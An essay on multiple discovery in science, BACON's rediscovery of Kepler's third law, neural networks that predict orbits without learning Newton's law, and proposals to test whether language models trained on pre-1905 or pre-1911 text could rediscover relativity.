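In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas asked whether inventions are inevitable, and published a list of 148 that two or more people had made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). The sociologist Robert Merton took the argument further in 1961. He thought that multiple discovery was normal, and that when a discovery had only one author, it was usually because news of the first success had stopped the others. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 multiple discoveries, and his breakdown of them allows a rough test.

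In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared discovery to blindfolded men reaching into a tree for apples. If there are as many men as apples and each man grabs one at random, the number of hands on any given apple follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so the probability of *k* hands is *e*⁻¹/*k*!. About 37% of the apples get no hands, 37% get one and 18% get two. The table scales this to 264 multiples and adds a version in which only 20 people can make each discovery, but each of them has a much better chance.

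| Independent discoverers | Merton's count | 1,000 people, each with 1 chance in 1,000 | 20 people, each with 1 chance in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 | 189 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 | 60 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 | 13 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 or more | 11 | under 1 | under 1 |

Both versions fit about equally well, except that Merton has too many discoveries with six or more authors, probably because some problems attract many more people than others. So a record of multiples can't tell us whether a thousand people could have made a discovery or only twenty. It doesn't show that discoveries are inevitable either, since on this model people miss as many ripe discoveries as they make exactly once. (Historians can't count the ones that everybody missed.)

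Merton thought individual scientists still mattered, because a genius does alone what would otherwise take a considerable number of others. He found 32 discoveries that Lord Kelvin and others had made independently. It took 30 other scientists to match them, some as distinguished as Hermann von Helmholtz and some much less so. Merton's view is very nearly the weak claim, and the Q model gives it a mechanism, since a higher hit rate on every paper adds up to many more discoveries over a career. These 32 discoveries count against the strong claim, because someone else also made each of them. But those people were trained scientists too, and we don't know how many had insight of their own.

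Lists of multiples also tend to count findings, and a finding can have more discoverers than the idea that explains it. Carl Wilhelm Scheele and Joseph Priestley isolated oxygen independently, but Priestley believed in phlogiston until he died, and Lavoisier was the one who changed the theory. Sometimes two people do reach the same idea, as Darwin and Wallace did with natural selection. Both said that reading Thomas Malthus on population had prompted it. Many other people had read Malthus, but Darwin and Wallace had each also spent years collecting animals and plants.

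## Kepler's third law and the programs that rediscovered it

If two people with the same preparation can reach the same idea, a program with that preparation might too. Herbert Simon and his colleagues tested this on a series of discoveries from the history of physics and chemistry. Their best-known case is the third law of planetary motion, which Johannes Kepler published in 1619: the square of a planet's period (the time it takes to orbit the Sun) is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun.

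### Discovery as search

In *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981) distinguished strong methods from weak ones to explain how ordinary problem solving could produce discoveries. A strong method fits one well-understood kind of problem, as the quadratic formula fits quadratic equations. A weak method can be used on almost any problem because it assumes very little about it. Weak methods include generating and testing candidates, which was Simon's answer to Polanyi, and closing the gap to a goal step by step.

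Simon and his colleagues thought that a scientist making a revolutionary discovery searches and backtracks like a novice, whereas everyday science is more like the work of an expert. Their reason was that nobody has strong methods for a new kind of problem. They accepted that the goal of a discovery is often vague, and suggested that Darwin may have been looking only for some way to put order into confusing data. But people solve large problems by splitting them into smaller ones, and Simon's group saw nothing special about the smaller problems in science.

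Memoirs are a poor test of this view, because scientists who write about "intuition" mostly mean that they did not notice how they reached the idea. In *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation*, Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983) proposed writing the supposed steps into a program, giving it the data the discoverer had, and seeing whether those steps were enough to make the discovery.

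### How BACON finds the law

Their program is called BACON, after the philosopher Francis Bacon. It takes a table of measurements and searches for a combination of columns that stays constant from row to row. For two quantities, the rules that matter are these:

- If a column has the same value in every row, report it as a law.
- If two columns rise together, add their ratio as a new column.
- If one column rises as the other falls, add their product as a new column.

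The program treats new columns exactly like measured ones, so it can apply the rules again to its own results.

*Rediscovering Kepler's Third Law* (Wolfram, 2019) lists modern values of 1.524 times Earth's distance from the Sun and a period of 1.881 years for Mars, and a period of 11.862 years for Jupiter. Jupiter's distance is 5.203 times Earth's.

| | Distance *D* | Period *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
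|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.00 |

*D* and *P* rise together, so the program computes their ratio, *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies it by *D* to get *D*²/*P*. That product rises as *D*/*P* falls, so the program multiplies it by *D*/*P* to get *D*³/*P*². The result is 1.00 for every planet, so the program stops.

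The rules leave some choices open. After the second step, *D* and *D*²/*P* also rise together, but their ratio is *P*/*D*, the inverse of the first new column. A program that tried every pair would waste a few steps on pairs like this. The program also needs a tolerance, because ratios computed from real measurements are never exactly constant. Kepler's 1618 figure for Saturn's distance, 9.510, gives a *D*³/*P*² of about 0.991, so a program with a tolerance of half a per cent would have rejected the law.

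### People who got the same numbers

In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), Qin and Simon gave the same problem to people. They tape-recorded 14 subjects looking for a law to summarize two columns of numbers. The columns were the planets' distances and periods, but they had no labels and the subjects did not know what they represented. Four of the 14 found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close. They mostly tried one formula after another against the numbers, using rules of thumb that resembled BACON's.

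Four of the 14 people found the law, which is 29%, though with so few people the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 58%. Even 8% is far too high for a rare gift. An ordinary person who is given the right two columns of data has a fair chance of finding the law.

The subjects did have two advantages over Kepler, since they knew there was a law to find and had grown up with algebra. The nineteenth-century historian of science Whewell warned that the step looks easy only in hindsight. He wrote that comparing the powers of two quantities is obvious only to people used to algebra, and that mathematicians in Kepler's time still mostly reasoned in geometry. By 1990, this skill that was rare in 1618 had become a Type 1 skill.

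### What the programmers had already decided

Before BACON started, someone had already decided to compare distance and period, to look for one formula covering all the planets, and to trust the numbers. Battleday and Gershman complain that the modellers behind such programs generally solved the hard problem beforehand. The philosopher of science Albrecht Heeffer has checked this complaint against the historical record.

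Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, points out that the first version of BACON was given three invented planets, at distances 1, 4 and 9 with periods 1, 8 and 27, which fit the law exactly. He shows that another formula, *P* = (11/60)*D*² + (17/12)*D* − 3/5, fits the same data just as well, and he suspects that BACON missed it because its designers had set up the rules to find Kepler's law.

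The rival formula is a weaker objection than it looks, because a quadratic has three adjustable constants and can be made to pass through any three such points. This one also gives Mercury, at a distance of 0.387, a period slightly below zero. The suspicion about the rules is harder to dismiss. Endlessly many formulas fit any finite table, and BACON's rules select among them by favoring products and ratios. Bradshaw and colleagues write that they debugged the early versions mainly on data for Kepler's third law, Ohm's law and the law of refraction, so success on those cases is not an independent test.

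A later version, BACON.3, used real distances, which Heeffer accepts as essentially the ones Kepler had. Instead of the period, it used the angle each planet moves through in a day, and Heeffer objects that Kepler's book has no such table. He also thinks the program's result for the Earth, 0.971, should have been 0.986 and blames a loose tolerance. He seems to have misread the column, because its figures match *D*³*s*², where *D* is the distance and *s* is the daily angle. For the Earth, *D* is 1 and *s* is 0.986, which gives 0.97.

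His strongest example comes from optics. To rediscover the law of refraction, which relates the sines of the angles at which light enters and leaves a surface, the programmers told BACON.4 to examine the sines. The historical data would have led it to the wrong law. Ptolemy's second-century table for light passing from air into water perfectly fits the formula *r* = (33*i* − *i*²)/4, where *i* is the angle of incidence in tens of degrees and *r* is the angle of refraction in degrees. It fits because whoever compiled the table smoothed it, making each increment half a degree smaller than the last, as Babylonian astronomers had done with their tables. Kepler worked from a medieval version by Witelo, saw that the increments shrank too evenly, and concluded that Witelo had adjusted his measurements. In a program that searches only for the best fit, that evenness would have counted in the wrong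 formula's favor.

### The reply from Simon's side

Bradshaw and colleagues, who did not claim that BACON covered all of science, wrote that gathering data and inventing instruments also matter and that existing theory often guides the work. Their narrower claim is that finding a law in data can be hard even when the data are already published. Around 1760, for example, the Scottish chemist Joseph Black worked out how the temperature of a mixture depends on what goes into it. He used data from experiments by Fahrenheit that were 25 to 35 years old and available in a standard textbook. Other chemists had the same data but missed the law.

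BACON also found Black's law, and in doing so it introduced a quantity that nobody had measured. Equal volumes of water at 20 and 80 degrees settle at 50 when mixed. If the hot liquid is mercury instead, the mixture settles at about 39, although mercury is far denser. The program had learned the averaging rule for water, and it found that the rule worked for other liquids only if each had its own number, which Black called its specific heat. Simon and colleagues thought that postulating such properties is part of what makes a law seem to explain the data instead of only describing them.

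This is a substantive answer to the charge that such programs can only rearrange what they receive. But the table had a column for the type of liquid, so somebody had already guessed that the type mattered. Bradshaw and colleagues also repeat Simon's hypothesis from 1958 that creative thinking differs from ordinary problem solving only in the vagueness of its problems and the persistence of the thinker. BACON received a precise problem, so its successes do not test the part about vagueness.

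A program could also choose the columns by search, but with only six known planets, it would find some patterns that were accidental. Suppose an astronomer had recorded 200 quantities for each planet. They form 19,900 pairs, and a computer could run BACON's rules on all of them almost instantly. If one pair in a thousand came out constant by accident, Kepler's law would appear in a list with about 20 meaningless results.

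The eighteenth-century Titius–Bode rule was such a false law. It gives the planets' distances as 0.4 + 0.3*k*, where *k* is 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It works well as far as Uranus, if the dwarf planet Ceres is included, but it puts Neptune at 38.8 when the real distance is about 30. Kepler's law survived because Isaac Newton derived a more exact version of it from gravity, in which *D*³/*P*² equals the combined mass of the planet and the Sun. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so its value should be about 0.1% above 1, a difference that a program with any reasonable tolerance would discard as noise.

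### What Kepler did that BACON did not

Kepler had to make the table first. He wrote that the law agreed with his seventeen years of work on the observations of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe. He also had to decide what sort of relation to look for, and he spent two decades trying wrong ones. In his first book, the *Mysterium Cosmographicum*, he spaced the planets by nesting the five regular solids inside one another. Whewell describes another rule Kepler tried in that book, that the increase in period is double the increase in distance. Mars is 52% farther from the Sun than the Earth is, so its year should be about 105% longer, but it is only 88% longer. In 1599 Kepler derived the distances from musical ratios and put Jupiter at 4.745 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, about 10% too small.

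Kepler made these attempts because he believed that God had ordered the universe by geometry. Most of what he inferred from this belief was false, but it kept him looking for a simple proportion between the planets. Madden, in *The Origins of Kepler’s Third Law*, finds both observation and theory in Kepler's earliest attempts to relate distances and periods, and Whewell thought that vague or mistaken physical reasoning had shaped the formulas Kepler tried. Bradshaw and colleagues, in contrast, call the third law a product of "pure Baconian induction" because no theory of the time determined its form.

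The record of the discovery is too thin to settle this, because Kepler did not explain where the idea came from. He wrote that it came to him on 8 March 1618, that he tested it, got the calculation wrong and rejected it, and that he returned to it on 15 May. It then agreed with the data so well that he thought at first he was dreaming. His arithmetic error, which BACON would not have made, shows that a correct idea can fail its test and need a second try, a possibility the simple model of attempts leaves out.

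Heeffer believes that Kepler started from a mathematical proportion and fitted it to the observations, the reverse of BACON's procedure. If so, BACON is a poor account of how Kepler found the law. Simon's broader theory would still hold, because proposing a formula and checking it is generate-and-test, one of his weak methods. Heeffer agrees that discovery can and must be explained as problem solving.

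Heeffer's study of Kepler's optics describes a case in which the frame was right but the search fell short. Kepler drew a diagram of a light ray bending in water and correctly guessed that the ratio of two of its line segments would stay the same at every angle. He tried eleven versions and ruled out each one, but two ratios that he did not try would have given him the law of refraction. Heeffer built a model that generates the candidates systematically. If both segments must start at the same point, there are only nine simple ones. Once Kepler had made his guess, a patient clerk might have found the law by checking the remaining ratios. Willebrord Snell and René Descartes, who had both read Kepler's book, found the law later, and Heeffer thinks they got the idea from it.

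### Equation finders since BACON

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, treats BACON as the ancestor of what is now called equation discovery or symbolic regression. A modern program of this type builds formulas from a list of operations, such as addition, multiplication and sine, scores them by how well they fit the data, and repeatedly alters the best ones. Such programs have far more computing power than BACON had, and often use deep learning to guide the search. King, who has built robot scientists, says researchers still have not solved the old problem of how a machine can change its own language of description and invent concepts that its designers did not specify.

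Computing power has grown more than the division of labour between modeller and program has changed. Battleday and Gershman note that AI Feynman, a well-known program that recovers physical laws from data, starts from a table in which the modeller has already chosen the quantity to explain and those that may explain it. The open question is whether a system could learn the right quantities for itself from raw observations.

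### Networks that predict orbits

Newton's laws explain the planetary paths that Kepler's laws describe, and they also apply to problems that have nothing to do with planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's laws. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, on 10 million simulated solar systems, each given as a sequence of positions. On systems it had not seen, its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet would not move.

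They then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the star and *r* is the distance between them. For our solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they used thousands of systems. A planet's orbit does not reveal its own mass, so they included two known forces from each test system, which left only the distance to vary. They ran symbolic regression on the network's predictions for five samples and got five different formulas. Three of them, including *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), do not contain the distance.

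Vafa and colleagues gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method, which estimates each force from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from those estimates all five times, so the equation finder did not cause the failure.

A network can apparently predict well while keeping only the information its predictions need. The same team trained networks on the board game Othello until nearly all their predicted moves were legal. When they had one reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong in ways that left the list of legal moves correct. They also gave three language models from 2025 a planet's path and ten of the forces, without saying that the numbers were forces, and most of the results were poor. Much stronger models have appeared since. Newton's law appears in the training data of all such models, so this experiment tests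 whether they recognise a known law. Testing discovery would need a model trained only on texts that predate the law.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin a random starting code, so the codes for neighbouring positions were initially no more alike than those for distant ones. Training only partly fixed this. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover positions from the trained codes, they got an *R*² of 0.86. The network therefore lacked the accurate positions it needed to calculate the planet's distance from the star.

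So Liu and colleagues fed a new network plain numbers, and added random noise to the past positions during training so that it would learn to recover from its own small errors. It predicted better than the best network with bins, but Newton's law still did not appear. When the network was given 100 past positions, its internal values encoded the shape of the ellipse almost exactly (*R*² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it was given only the last two, *R*² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

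The network with the longer view, which fits ellipses, made better predictions than the other. Someone choosing on accuracy alone would have kept it, so training for better prediction does not by itself lead from Kepler to Newton.

Liu and colleagues regard their changes as mild and general, and the changes are milder than building Newton's laws of motion into the network, as some earlier researchers did. But they chose two positions because they knew that in Newton's mechanics two successive positions determine the next, so the old complaint about BACON applies here too. They also concede that their method of reading out the force works only for someone who knows to look for it, and that the network does not produce an equation. Vafa and colleagues had already argued that such readings show which information a network contains, but not whether it uses that information on a new task.

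The two-position result also depends on every star pulling equally hard, as in the simulated data of Liu and colleagues. The stars in Vafa's data range from half to five times the Sun's mass. If the pull varies, two positions no longer determine the next one, and the network needs at least a third position to work out how strong the pull is. The number of past positions the network should see therefore depends on the physics it is supposed to discover.

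## Relativity and the test of rediscovery from earlier texts

Kepler's third law was a pattern in numbers that astronomers had already collected. Special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, changed what physicists meant by time, and that change was not in any table of measurements. It is therefore the strongest candidate for a discovery that needed Type 3 skill. But other physicists had already worked out much of the theory, and the more they had worked out, the weaker the case is.

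### What physicists had by 1905

Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light was a wave in a medium called the ether, which filled all of space. The Earth moves round the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, so it should move through the ether, and light should take slightly different times to cover the same distance in different directions. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this difference in 1887. They split a beam of light, sent the halves along perpendicular paths and recombined them, with the apparatus on a stone slab that floated on mercury, but they did not find the difference.

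To calculate the expected effect, let each path have length *L*, let *c* be the speed of light and let the apparatus move through the ether at speed *v*. Relative to the apparatus, light moving along the direction of motion travels out at *c* − *v* and back at *c* + *v*, so the round trip takes *L*/(*c* − *v*) + *L*/(*c* + *v*) = (2*L*/*c*)/(1 − *v*²/*c*²). Across the direction of motion, the round trip takes (2*L*/*c*)/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²), which is slightly less. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through the ether shorten in the direction of travel by the factor √(1 − *v*²/*c*²), which makes the two times equal. The Earth would shorten by about five parts in a billion, or about six centimetres across its diameter.

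By 1904 Lorentz also had equations for converting positions and times measured at rest in the ether into values for a moving system. The equation for time is *t*′ = (*t* − *vx*/*c*²)/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *x* is the position. Lorentz regarded *t*′ as a mathematical aid. According to *LLMs can’t jump* (Zahavy, 2026), the French mathematician Henri Poincaré called it "fictitious time".

Poincaré was closer to Einstein than that phrase suggests. He had written that nobody directly perceives whether two distant events are simultaneous. He had interpreted Lorentz's *t*′ as the time that moving observers would read from clocks they set by exchanging light signals. In a 1904 lecture he listed the principle of relativity among the general principles of physics. But he kept the ether, and with it a distinction between true time and the apparent time of moving observers.

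### What Einstein changed

Einstein started from two principles. The laws of physics are the same for all observers moving at constant velocity, and light in a vacuum has the same speed, *c*, for all of them. The two seem contradictory, because someone chasing a light beam at speed *v* should see it pull away at *c* − *v*. That subtraction assumes that this person and a bystander agree about times and distances, and Einstein gave up this assumption.

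The consequences follow by school algebra. If a clock ticks each time a pulse of light crosses the gap *L* between two mirrors, a tick takes *L*/*c* for someone travelling with the clock. For someone who sees the clock move sideways at speed *v*, the pulse follows a longer, slanted path. If the tick takes time *T* for this observer, Pythagoras's theorem gives (*cT*)² = *L*² + (*vT*)², so *T* = (*L*/*c*)/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). The moving clock runs slow by the same factor that appears in Lorentz's equations. Einstein derived all of those equations from his two principles, without the ether or any assumption about the forces inside matter, and took *t*′ to be simply the time.

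Stated like this, the problem of 1905 was a set of three beliefs that could not all be true.

| Belief given up | What follows | Who took this route |
|---|---|---|
| The laws are the same for all steadily moving observers | An ether exists, and contraction hides our motion through it | Lorentz |
| The speed of light does not depend on its source | Light from a moving lamp travels faster or slower | Walter Ritz, in 1908 |
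| Everyone agrees about time | Special relativity | Einstein |

On this view, Einstein made a better choice among existing ideas. Someone who picked a row of the table at random would have been right one time in three. Einstein later said that he had tried the second route himself and dropped it, as Simon's account of discovery as search with backtracking would predict. His friend Michele Besso also helped him by talking the problem through, and Einstein thanked him in the 1905 paper.

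But nobody in 1905 had the table. Writing its last row required noticing that physicists could give up the belief that observers agree about time. Poincaré had noticed this and still kept the ether, so noticing was not enough. Experiments could not settle the choice either, because Lorentz's equations and Einstein's gave the same predictions for optical experiments. Einstein's version was better because it needed fewer assumptions and led to new physics, including the equivalence of mass and energy later in 1905. Einstein's choice looks like research taste of a very high order, and it is hard to find a step in the story that needs a separate mental process.

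### Zahavy's argument that language models can't jump

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind considers Einstein's next theory, general relativity, and reaches a different conclusion. He uses three kinds of inference that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished and illustrated with a bag of beans. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If all the beans in the bag are white and these beans came from the bag, then these beans are white. Induction infers a rule from cases and results. If these beans came from the bag and are white, we infer that all the beans in the bag are white. Abduction infers an explanation for a result. If all the beans in the bag are white and these beans are white, then perhaps they came from the bag. Zahavy also counts inventing a new rule to explain something surprising as abduction.

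Einstein drew a similar picture in a 1952 letter to Maurice Solovine, a friend with whom he had read Poincaré in Bern. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes the sketch as having experience at the bottom and axioms at the top. An intuitive jump leads from experience to the axioms, deduction leads from the axioms to testable statements, and scientists check those statements against experience. Zahavy argues that large language models (LLMs) have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the jump.

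His evidence is the history of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In 1907, while writing a review of special relativity, Einstein realised that someone falling freely from a roof would feel no gravity. He later imagined a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor reaches them all at the same time, just as if they were falling. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, an idea now called the equivalence principle.

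Zahavy argues that induction could not have produced this principle, because Newton's theory was not in crisis. Its one known failure was a small drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds (about an eightieth of a degree) per century, which astronomers blamed on an unseen planet, Vulcan. Deduction could not have produced it either, because deduction needs premises. Zahavy thinks Einstein reached the principle by simulating bodily sensations, and he proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act.

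Zahavy concedes that a modern LLM could plausibly do other parts of the work. In 1912 and 1913 Einstein and his friend Marcel Grossmann discarded nearly correct equations, which Grossmann had found, because they wrongly believed that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity. Finding the mistake took two years, and Einstein then presented four papers in four weeks in November 1915. Zahavy regards this stage as a search that an LLM could plausibly carry out from Einstein's assumptions. He also thinks a model could notice that Maxwell's constant speed of light conflicts with Newton's absolute time, as it might flag a bug in a program.

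### How well the argument holds up

The argument fits special relativity badly. The theory had a failed experiment behind it and a contradiction between two theories, which Zahavy agrees a machine might detect. The Decoder's report on his paper describes a narrower version of his claim, in which models can choose the most plausible explanation from known candidates but cannot invent a cause that nobody has put into words. By 1905, other people had put every ingredient of special relativity into words. So on Zahavy's own distinction, a machine might have been able to discover it.

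Max Planck's work of 1900, which began quantum theory, does not fit well either. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) traces his hypothesis to a contradiction inside the mathematical theory, with no bodily simulation involved. Planck also had new measurements to match. The paper says that imagined sensations may have been enough for Einstein, but that there is no sign that every discovery needs them.

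The data already contained a clue in 1907. The mass that resists a push and the mass that gravity pulls on are equal, and Loránd Eötvös had confirmed this to about one part in a billion. Newton's theory allows the equality but doesn't explain it. A program that looked only for errors would miss this coincidence, but one that also looked for unexplained coincidences would list it. Einstein still had to make the jump from this known fact to his falling observer, which he said gave the fact a deep physical meaning.

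Zahavy's account of how Einstein jumped relies partly on what Einstein said about his own thinking. Dunbar's postdoc could not reconstruct his own discovery a few months later, which is a reason for caution about such reports. The thought experiment can also be described in a paragraph, and a model can reason about a falling box from that description, even if a person first thought of the box by imagining how it would feel.

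*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tests part of the dispute experimentally. It breaks the jump into four steps and examines two. First it measures which answer a model gives by default. Then it sets problems whose constraints rule out that default and leave only one correct structure, apart from the choice of names. Several models abandoned the default and found the correct structure. Their task resembled that of a physicist who is given Einstein's two principles and has to give up the usual way of adding speeds. The experiment did not test how a model might come up with the constraints itself, which Zahavy considers the difficult part.

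The opposite error is also possible. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* points out that a model may offer a good explanation because its training text already contained one. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) uses evidence from mathematics to question whether the jump is a single capacity.

### Systems trained to predict within a framework

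A neural network learns by reducing its prediction error, and under Newton's theory that error was already close to zero. Zahavy infers that training would not have led such a system to replace Newton's concepts of space and time. It would more likely have patched the theory with something like Vulcan, the planet once proposed to explain Mercury's orbit.

Patching is often right, though. Astronomers found Neptune in 1846 because the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had proposed that an unseen planet caused irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. He later proposed another unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but it did not exist. Both times he kept the framework and added an object. A system that always rebuilt physics when an orbit looked wrong would have missed Neptune, so replacing the framework is useful only to someone who can tell when to do it.

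The argument is sound for a system that only minimises error on a fixed set of observations. Lorentz's theory and Einstein's would have scored the same on the optical data of 1905, and a network that had learned to fit ellipses beat one that had learned Newton's force. The argument is weaker for a language model asked to list a theory's assumptions and drop them one at a time, because the training objective explains only why the model wouldn't do this unprompted.

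Human training has a similar effect. Most physicists in 1905 did not replace the framework either. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, writes that he was a straight-A student who could predict exam questions but turned out to be a mediocre researcher who found it very hard to question what he had learned.

Perhaps the people who do replace it have strong convictions about what a theory should look like. Ian Leslie, who writes the newsletter The Ruffian, compares such convictions to search heuristics that send scientists looking for explanations the data do not suggest. His examples include Michael Faraday's religious belief that the forces of nature are one and Einstein's belief in a unified universe. If he is right, a programmer could build such a conviction into a program as a preference for certain kinds of theory. But Kepler's convictions led him to his mistaken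 model of nested solids as well as to his third law, and we hear less about the people whose convictions led to no discovery.

### How a rediscovery test works

Historical arguments will not settle whether a machine could have made Einstein's step. A rediscovery test could, at least in principle:

1. Choose a discovery and a date just before it.
2. Collect text from before that date and remove anything later that has slipped in.
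3. Train a model on this text alone, and teach it to answer questions without using modern examples.
4. Check that the model knows about events before the date and not about events after it.
5. Give it the puzzle that scientists faced at the time, without pointing to the solution.
6. Have people who know the history judge its answers, including wrong ones.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, uses a version of this test as his benchmark for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across all kinds of mental work. He asks whether a system could come up with relativity from the information Einstein had. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports a more specific version, which asks whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues,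 2026) refers to the "AGI Einstein test" and cites a 2025 TIME magazine article about Hassabis.

The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. By then Einstein had published special relativity and the equivalence principle, and had used the latter to predict that gravity bends light. A full library from 1911 would therefore include the step that Zahavy considers impossible for an LLM. The remaining work was mostly the search for equations, which he thinks a modern LLM could do. A cutoff of 1904 would test special relativity, and one of 1906 would test the equivalence principle.

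### Models trained on old text

Several groups have trained such models from scratch, because asking a modern model to pretend does not work well. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that when modern models were asked to write as someone from 1914, up to 20% of their texts, depending on the model, included a disclaimer that the writer was unfamiliar, as of 1914, with something from a later date. The same study trained a small model, GPT-1914, on books from 1880 to 1914, and estimated that renting the computers would have cost about $1,440.

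Luo and colleagues compared their model, TypewriterLM, with several others. The table shows how many historical events from before its cutoff each model could date and explain, and how many multiple-choice school science questions it answered correctly. Guessing would score about 25% on the science questions.

| Model | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled | School science |
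|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | about 22 billion | 1900 | 5.6% | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 1913 | 6.2% | 43.3% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | 1930 | 34.5% | 55.8% |

A modern model with only 4 billion parameters got 77.4% of the science questions right. Two smaller historical models, TimeCapsuleLLM (London texts, 1800 to 1875) and Mr. Chatterbox (Victorian texts), recalled almost none of the events. Luo and colleagues also mention Ranke-4B, a family of models trained on 80 billion tokens with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

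talkie, the strongest of these, is no use for testing relativity because its texts run to the end of 1930. Levine and colleagues suggest other targets, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but they report no discovery of this kind. They did test whether models trained on text from before 1931 could learn to program in Python from examples. The successes were all one-line programs or small edits of the examples. In one, the model turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus. Performance rose slowly as the models got larger.

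Michael Hla's models have suitable training cutoffs for this test. *GPT-1905* has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers. According to its documentation, it has information about Lorentz's electron theory but none about special relativity. Hla trained a sister model on general texts and then physics texts from before 1900, taught it to follow instructions, and finished with reinforcement learning aimed at discovery, as listed in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. But models of this size fail most school science questions. If one of them missed relativity, its general weakness could easily be the cause, and a single answer that sounded like relativity could be luck.

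### What makes the test hard to run

Some text written after the cutoff date gets into the training data. An earlier version of talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one has learned some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM had learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, and traced this to their date filter. The recorded date for a journal or other series can be the year it began, so the filter let through later volumes of long-running series. This is a particular problem for relativity, because physicists argued about it in journals founded decades before 1905.

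On average the leakage is small. TypewriterLM could date and explain at most 0.1% of events after its cutoff. But one leaked textbook chapter could spoil a test on relativity without changing that figure. Levine and colleagues found that the more accurate modern systems for reading scanned pages sometimes insert modern facts into old text. Teaching a model to converse can also let in modern ideas. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern Anthropic model, to grade talkie's answers, and a grader that knows relativity could reward answers that lean towards it.

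There is also too little early text to train a strong model, and the scans are often poor. In one experiment, a model learned only 30% as efficiently from standard machine transcriptions as from human ones, though simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That model would be far weaker than the ones now doing physics, and a 1905 cutoff would leave even less text.

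Physics makes up little of the available text. Papers from the Royal Society supply only 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training text, and nearly all the rest is books. Its sources are also in English, while Einstein published in German and Poincaré mostly in French. Text from the last years before the cutoff can be scarce too. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff, measured how well the model predicted histories of successive years. Its predictions began to worsen before 1840, because the court chronicles in its training text ended in 1820. A model with a 1905 cutoff may similarly have learned the physics of 1880 better than that of 1904, when Lorentz published his final equations.

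A prompt that presents the Michelson–Morley result with Maxwell's equations and asks for a theory that fits both gives away part of the discovery, as Battleday and Gershman would point out. That hint is fair, but asking the model to reconsider time would not be. In 1900 Lord Kelvin had already publicly named the Earth's motion through the ether as one of two clouds over physics.

Some researchers disguise the answer and use a modern model. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite known discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms and ask models to reconstruct the solutions. This lets researchers test capable systems, but a model may recognise a disguised puzzle, and whoever wrote it chose what to include. Mossel (2026) objects more broadly to claims that language models have discovered something, because outsiders can't search the training data to check whether the finding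 was new.

Near misses are hard to score. Suppose a model produced Lorentz's equations and called *t*′ a mathematical convenience. A judge who compared formulas would pass it, but by that standard Lorentz had discovered special relativity by 1904. A judge who asked for Einstein's interpretation might fail Poincaré, who had most of it. Einstein would have failed a test of general relativity in 1913, when he and Grossmann rejected equations that were nearly right. And if a model gives a thousand answers and an expert who knows the result picks the right one, the expert has supplied the judgement that Einstein had to supply himself. A fair test would make the model choose among its own answers and would report how many attempts it needed.

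### AI in theoretical physics in 2026

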